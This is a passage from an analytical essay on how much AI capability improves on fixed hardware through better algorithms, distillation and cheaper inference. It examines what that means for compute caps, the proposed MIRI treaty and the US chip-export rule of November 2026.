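Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much the transformer improved on the LSTM, the leading earlier design. They trained models of both kinds in a range of sizes and recorded each model's loss on text it had not seen. They then calculated the ratio of the compute the two designs needed to reach the same loss. This ratio depended on which loss they chose.

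| Point of comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| Loss that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ operations | 7.9 times |
| A lower loss | 29 times |
| Typical training compute in 2017 | 77 times |
| Typical training compute in 2023, about 10²² operations | 352 times |

The gain grows because the two designs improve at different rates as compute increases. Suppose the loss of the old design falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is compute, and that of the new design in proportion to *C*^(−*b*), with *b* larger than *a*. To match the new design, the old one needs *C*^(*b*/*a*), so the gain is:

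*C*^(*b*/*a*) / *C* = *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

If *b* were 1.25 times *a* (an invented figure), a 10,000-fold increase in compute would multiply the gain by 10.

### Most of the gain appears only at large scale

An analysis published in 2024 estimated that better algorithms had made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain. They took a small modern transformer and reversed its improvements one at a time, including changes to how it encodes word positions and how it adjusts its parameters during training. Most of these improvements had increased efficiency less than twofold. Multiplied together, the individual gains would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, but the measured figure was only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlap.

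Other studies suggest a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into pieces. Together these give:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

At small scale, the researchers could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold. At the scale of 2023, they could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year. The switch from the LSTM to an early transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of data contributed 3.7, and the remaining improvements contributed 2.6. Measured logarithmically, changes whose value depends on scale make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain.

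So developers whose hardware never grows can still gain a lot from better methods, but only if they have enough hardware to begin with. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations would have gained only about 20-fold from the methods invented between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 1.3-fold per year. That is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would bring in ten years. A developer limited to 10²² operations would have gained 3,360-fold from the same methods.

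The large figures are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to models thousands of times larger. A slight error in how fast the LSTM improves would change the result greatly, and few people have studied how best to train large LSTMs. The right settings can matter as much as the design. For example, one study found that, with carefully chosen settings, a simple method of training transformers did almost as well as its main alternative, though researchers had long thought it much worse.

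Measured progress can also grow when the method stays the same. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent per year, only because the LSTM falls further behind at larger scales, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Past progress measured against an old design is therefore a poor guide to how much today's methods will improve.

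### Estimates from benchmarks

Loss on ordinary text misses some of what makes a model useful, so other researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that even models that never took the same test can be compared. In their statistical model, an AI system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. They found that the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of roughly four to eight each year.

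This is faster than the 2.1-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, perhaps partly because benchmark scores also reflect what developers do after the initial training on text. The most important recent example is training models to reason before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved models about as much as using ten times the compute in initial training would, but they left it out of their own figures.

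The research group Epoch AI gives a lower rate. It estimates that better training techniques and data reduce the compute needed to develop an equally capable model by a factor of about three each year. It also reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, outperformed Meta's Llama 3 although its developers used about a tenth as much compute.

### The falling cost of a given score

The cost of using AI has fallen faster than any of these estimates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold per year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, an OpenAI model, apparently o3-mini, scored 75 percent in January 2025 at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6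 Luna scored just as well for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less.

The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold per year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold per year. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Costs also fall faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold per year) than in games (7- to 10-fold). An earlier Epoch AI study found a wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and score.

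AI can become cheaper through better methods, cheaper chips or smaller profits, but only better methods would help someone who has to keep the same hardware. Roodman and Bye do not separate the three, but they report that the cost of AI has fallen six times as fast as the cost of computing in general, which allows a rough estimate. If they are comparing exponential rates, the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of AI implies that computing became cheaper by a factor of 13^(1/6), or about 1.5, per year.

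*The Price of Progress* (2025) provides an estimate for methods. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold per year. To remove the effect of competition, it looked only at open models, which anyone can download and many companies can offer. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold decline per year to better algorithms. Applying that to the 13-fold figure leaves:

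13 / (1.5 × 3) ≈ 2.9

So changes in pricing, and anything else the other two estimates miss, would account for another factor of nearly three. This split is rough because the studies used different benchmarks and periods, but it suggests that with fixed hardware, the cost of a given score would fall about threefold per year rather than 13-fold. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the decline.

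Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token (a short piece of text) fell by about 40 percent per year for models of equal capability. Zhu measured this with a price index for the whole market, similar to those statistical agencies use for computers, built from 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores. Half of the total decline came in two months when important new models arrived, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

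The two results need not conflict. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a particular score, while Zhu averages across cheap and expensive models. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that reaches that score will see prices fall faster than the market average. Zhu measures the price per token, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. When he looked at the price per completed task, he found no clear decline, though he had usable data for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the data behind the 13-fold estimate.

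Zhu also found signs in six of the nine benchmarks he could test that some models had seen the questions during training. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated decline by about half in two of his three statistical treatments. Other studies that rely on benchmark scores could have the same problem.

| Source | What became cheaper | Factor per year |
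|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability | 4 to 8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Use at a given score, from better algorithms only | 3 |
| Roodman and Bye | Use at a given score, from all causes | 13 |
| Zhu | Tokens from models of equal capability | 1.7 |

### Small models on one graphics card

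The most direct test is to keep the hardware the same and see what newer models can do on it. Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best ones that fit on a single consumer graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. Epoch estimates that this card can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, at about half a byte each.

In data up to August 2025, small models took about seven months to match the scores of earlier leading models on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning. They took about 12 months in LM Arena, where users choose the better of two answers.

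Some of this catching up came from better hardware, since the previous card could hold only about 28 billion parameters. The models in the next table are all about the same size and fit on the newer card. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model with about 32 billion parameters | Released | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1's distilled version of Qwen | January 2025 | 62% |
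| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 67% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 74% |

In ten months, models that run on the same card went from missing more than half of the questions to missing about a quarter. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models when it came out in December 2024, scored 75 percent.

This is strong evidence that capability can rise on fixed hardware, but the later models also do more computing per question. All but the first are reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, so the user waits longer. Long chains also take up memory. At 20,000 tokens, a model's record of its own text would need about 15 gibibytes. Adding the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model and other overhead brings the total to about 33 gibibytes, more than the card's 30, so the user would have to compress something further.

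Small models also tend to match larger ones on some tasks but not others. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the 60 percent of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On MMLU-Pro it scored only 52 percent, compared with Claude's 77. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the delay may be longer in everyday use than on benchmarks. The longer delay in LM Arena is consistent with this.

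### Learning from larger models

Small models have caught up partly with help from large ones. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large model's answers, so it learns from worked solutions instead of having to discover how to solve each problem. DeepSeek trained its distilled version of Qwen on answers from its much larger R1 model, and the score rose from 47 to 62 percent with no increase in size.

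The runner who learned SF's method for remembering digits had a similar advantage but still had to practice for many hours, whereas a developer can use a large model to generate solutions in bulk and train many small models on them.

Distillation makes it harder to say what fixed hardware can achieve. A distilled model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher, and without that larger model, the small one might have taken much longer to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason. The table of scores on a single card includes at least one distilled model, so it shows both how quickly methods improve and how quickly abilities spread from large computers to small ones.

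### What extra compute still adds

Larger training runs still produce better models. In the summer of 2025, the best model in the table scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, while xAI's much larger Grok 4 scored 87 percent, with half as many wrong answers. Small models were catching up to the earlier scores of the leading models, which had since improved.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling the key to AI progress. Growth rates support attributing at least a large share of progress to it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold per year. If methods improved 2.1-fold a year, the combined effect was equivalent to 8.6 times more compute each year (4.1 × 2.1), and methods contributed about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If the higher estimate from Ho and colleagues is right, methods would have contributed half or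 more.

These figures also separate methods from compute too sharply, because some of the best new methods are ways to use more compute. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points for models that do not reason. Reasoning was a new method, but it worked by having models do much more computing before they answered. Braun's chess network similarly did more computing when it searched before choosing a move.

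Finding better methods also takes compute. An idea that is very valuable at large scale can help little in a small experiment, or even make performance worse. In 2020, researchers studying how to use extra compute recommended spending most of it on larger models and relatively little on more data. They were wrong, partly because their models were small. In 2022, another team found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The two approaches worked about equally well at the scale of the first experiments, but at the scale of 2023 models the newer one was 3.7 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make it harder to discover better methods, as well as to benefit from them.

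### How this differs from variation between people

Human brains share one basic design, and people differ in their genes, development and experience. AI models can differ in design, training data and size, often all at once. A gap between two models can therefore come from a new invention, and Grace thought we can learn little about that kind of cause from human differences. Step 4 of the argument is that AI can improve greatly on fixed hardware. Looking at AI directly is a much better way to assess this claim than reasoning from von Neumann's brain.

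The nearest AI equivalent of teaching one person is the distilled version of Qwen, which received further training but kept the same number of parameters. Qwen's gain was broader than most gains from human training. Its score on an index of several tests rose from 26 to 41, though its MMLU-Pro score rose only from 70 to 74 percent. The index gives considerable weight to the kinds of problems reasoning models are trained on, so the choice of tests may explain some of the apparent breadth.

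## What follows for limits on computing hardware?

If AI can improve on fixed hardware, a limit on hardware may become less effective over time. The strong version of this argument starts from von Neumann's brain, which ran on about 20 watts, so at least that much ability is physically possible on very little power. Better methods should bring AI closer to that level on less and less hardware, so a cap on chips that is safe today won't stay safe.

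The 2023 essay written for Open Philanthropy's contest argues that limits on unlicensed computing may have to be well below what it took to make GPT-4, or even GPT-3, because algorithms will improve. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The essay's example of sufficient measures is a fictional world in which the public has computers at roughly the level of the 1980s.

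Differences between people show, as the brain's existence alone does not, that limiting an AI system to the hardware of one brain would not limit it to the ability of an average person. But they don't show how soon engineers will match any brain, which matters because it determines whether a cap would work for three years or for 30.

### Could one gaming PC be enough?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks there is a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI that does science as well as von Neumann and at human speed. He puts the chance at 85 percent that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both figures assume that people have known how to build such an AI for about three years, so neither is a forecast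 of when it will arrive.

Byrnes uses the brain's own processing as an upper limit:

1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, each passing on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times per second. That makes at most 10¹⁴ signals per second.
2. He counts one computer operation per signal. This is the low end of a range of 1 to 100 in a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith.
3. An AI does not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes thousands of times more work. Byrnes thinks that avoiding this kind of detour could save a factor of 100, though he doesn't justify the number. He therefore considers 10¹⁴ operations per second a cautious estimate.
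4. The graphics card performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is nearly the same.
5. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in language models, and that this comes to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then store roughly 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times per second.

The calculation would be the same for an average person as for von Neumann, because it is based on counts of synapses and signals. Differences between people affect only what we should expect 10¹⁴ operations per second to achieve.

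In June 2024 Byrnes revised the fifth step, raising his limit on stored information to about 100 gigabytes. A reader had reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept both probabilities because he had already allowed for errors of this size. In December 2025 he added an example to support the third step. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that imitated it perfectly needed a PC running at 3,000 megahertz, but less exact programs had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

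Jacob Cannell objects that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only on dense tables of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. By his estimate, a network like the brain would have to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes per second from memory. The card can fetch only 10¹², so the network would need about 100 cards. Another reader calculates that storing one byte for each connection would take 68 terabytes. Byrnes replies that the brain probably uses many connections to store each piece of information, and that an AI could store it more compactly.

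Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 3,600 times the card's speed, even though their question set a lower standard than von Neumann. Byrnes himself worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with extra hardware.

The range from one card to several thousand matters a great deal for enforcement. Inspectors could find a building with thousands of cards, but Byrnes reports that people had already bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s, apparently mostly for their own gaming PCs. Energy matters much less, because an AI that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which would cost about $2 per hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

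### Training and running

A cap on training could work even if a gaming PC can run the finished system. Byrnes points out that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain processing as one year of the engineer's work. The researcher Holden Karnofsky estimated that the corresponding ratio for AI might be several hundred million, apparently by extrapolating from language models.

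At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a year of work takes 3.2 × 10²¹ operations. The training compute would then be:

20 × 3.2 × 10²¹ ≈ 6 × 10²² operations, or a fifth of GPT-3's

300 million × 3.2 × 10²¹ ≈ 10³⁰ operations, or about three million times GPT-3's

A cap at GPT-3's level would therefore stop an AI that learns like present language models, but not one that learns as efficiently as a child. We don't know which of the two a future system will resemble more.

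Byrnes doubts that the ratio matters much for policy. He expects the parameters of any dangerous system to leak eventually, and adapting a leaked system takes far less compute than training a new one. So a cap on training is mainly useful before such a system exists. After that, governments would also have to limit running such systems.

A limit on the chips used to run AI would reduce the total work AI could do, even if it made no single system less capable. If each AI needs 10¹⁴ operations per second and one of Nvidia's H100 data center chips can deliver 10¹⁵ in practice, 16 chips could run 160 copies and a data center with 100,000 chips could run a million. If each copy were as capable as John von Neumann, a million could do far more research, or far more damage, than 160. Developers could also use the extra chips to run each copy faster or to build larger and more capable systems.

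### Can the largest developers stay ahead?

Better methods help everyone, including those with the most hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training a program to classify ImageNet photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone can get better performance from the same budget. Developers with the most compute should therefore find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and could use their lead to prepare defenses.

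Suppose one developer can use 10²⁶ operations and another 10²², and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. The smaller developer will match the larger one's present results after about 8.4 years (3^8.4 ≈ 10,000). If a cap holds the larger developer to 10²⁴ operations, its lead shrinks to about 4.2 years. A cap that applies to everyone therefore also reduces the lead that responsible developers could use for defense, so it is hard to rely on both the cap and the lead.

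Pilz and colleagues make an exception for tasks with a natural ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. The leaders' advantage shrinks on these tasks because a nearly perfect program can't improve much. They also note that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defense that even a better model can't prevent the harm.

Byrnes makes this last point more broadly, arguing that whether an AI can cause a pandemic depends mainly on its absolute ability, not on whether a stronger AI exists elsewhere. The owners of the stronger AI might fail to coordinate, or might never try to protect everyone else. He compares this with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The world's many clever people and powerful institutions have not managed to ban it.

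This is a good answer for harms that one small group can cause and nobody can easily stop. It is weaker for harms such as attacks on computer networks, where defenders with better AI can find and repair flaws first. It also assumes that small systems can reach the dangerous level, and Byrnes and his critics disagree about whether they can.

### How proposed limits allow for better methods

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest a treaty led by the United States and China with three kinds of limits:

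- **Training.** The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- **Chips.** Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- **Research.** Governments would restrict research on more capable general AI, including better training algorithms.

The limits on training and chips complement each other. Sixteen chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would pass 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small secret cluster could therefore evade monitoring quite easily but could not quickly carry out a banned run.

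The reason for restricting research is that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues assume that this amount falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, governments would have to reduce the size of the smallest cluster they monitor at the same rate, and eventually monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps, which would give little warning. The researchers cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

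A ban on research into better algorithms is much harder to enforce than a ban on large data centers. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Under their proposal, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also want the treaty to begin before AI can automate AI research, because AI that can do this might find better algorithms fast enough to make up for the missing hardware.

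*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes limiting the computation used to run AI models as well as to train them. Its example limits are 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running. A distilled model's total would include the compute used to train its teacher, so distillation would not avoid the training limit. But if Byrnes is right that 10¹⁴ operations per second is enough to match von Neumann, the limit on running would still allow a million AIs of that ability at once.

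### A fixed threshold after five years

Suppose that governments ban training above 10²⁴ operations in late 2025, never change the threshold and don't restrict research. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as close to the frontier at the time, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would rule it out. If methods improve threefold per year, as Scher and colleagues assume on the basis of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), then after five years:

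3⁵ = 243

10²⁴ × 243 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations

A legal training run in late 2030 could produce a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train with the methods of 2025, about 60 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 took. The threshold would allow a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 after 15 months. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10²¹ operations by 2030, below the level at which monitoring starts in the proposed treaty. They would also have to lower the limit of 16 chips to a fifteenth of one chip, which has less computing power than a single gaming card.

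The result depends heavily on the rate, as the table shows. Its last column gives the time until an RTX 4090, running for a year, could match a 2025 run of 10²⁴ operations. The card can perform about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so methods would first have to improve about 380-fold.

| Yearly improvement in methods | What a run of 10²⁴ operations is worth after five years | Compared with DeepSeek-R1 | Years until one gaming card can match it |
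|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (assumed, if a ban slows research) | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 2 times | 15 |
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 10 times | 8 |
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 60 times | 5 |
| 8-fold (the highest recent estimate) | 3.3 × 10²⁸ | 8,000 times | 3 |

The higher rates probably overstate what would happen under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains depended on large-scale training, which a cap would limit. The last column is likely too low for the same reason, and also because a large model may not fit in the card's memory.

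Better methods may also reduce the computing needed for existing capabilities faster than they create new capabilities. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of distillation, in which an existing model is used to train a smaller one. Under a ban, developers could distill models that already exist, which might quickly bring legal models up to the level of the best earlier ones. Going beyond that level would be harder without a better model to distill.

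On the other hand, a threshold on training compute doesn't cover the compute that a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models gain much of their ability from that compute, so a model under the threshold could become more capable than expected from its training compute.

The strong conclusion holds only for fixed caps, because governments can lower a cap as methods improve. But if methods improve threefold a year, governments would have to lower it every year, without a reliable way to measure how fast secret methods were improving. If a gaming PC is enough to reach the dangerous level, they would eventually be unable to lower the cap further without controlling home computers.

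### The chip rule of November 2026

Existing limits on hardware mostly control who can get chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the restrictions, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026).

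Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation), or about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, and data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license.

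This threshold is far higher than the one in the proposed treaty. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 760 of them could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in about two months. The rule also doesn't adjust for better methods, so the same 760 chips will be able to produce more capable models each year.

Even so, Chinese developers expect it to slow them down. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is only a worst-case forecast. But Moonshot would have little reason to expect such a delay if better methods could quickly replace the missing chips, so the forecast is good evidence that hardware still limits what a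 leading developer can do.

Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with about three trillion parameters in November. The Business Times reports that the new rule could delay the release until 2027. However, the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Limits on chips and on distillation therefore work together. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation from American models could make the chip controls less effective.

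Z.AI has also tried to make up for missing hardware with a better design. In the same month it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If that is accurate, the new design reduces the model size needed for the same performance by a factor of about three or four. That is a large gain, but the company still wants to train the larger model, so it evidently still needs more chips.

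In the long run, the controls may encourage China to make better chips of its own, as experts suggest in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026). A limit on imported chips alone would then lose its effect even if methods stopped improving.

Governments also sometimes loosen limits. In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It went from presuming that it would refuse licenses to considering applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The official text in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount that customers in the United States receive. The stricter rule on remote access came ten months later. A threshold that has to fall threefold every year would need much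 steadier political support.
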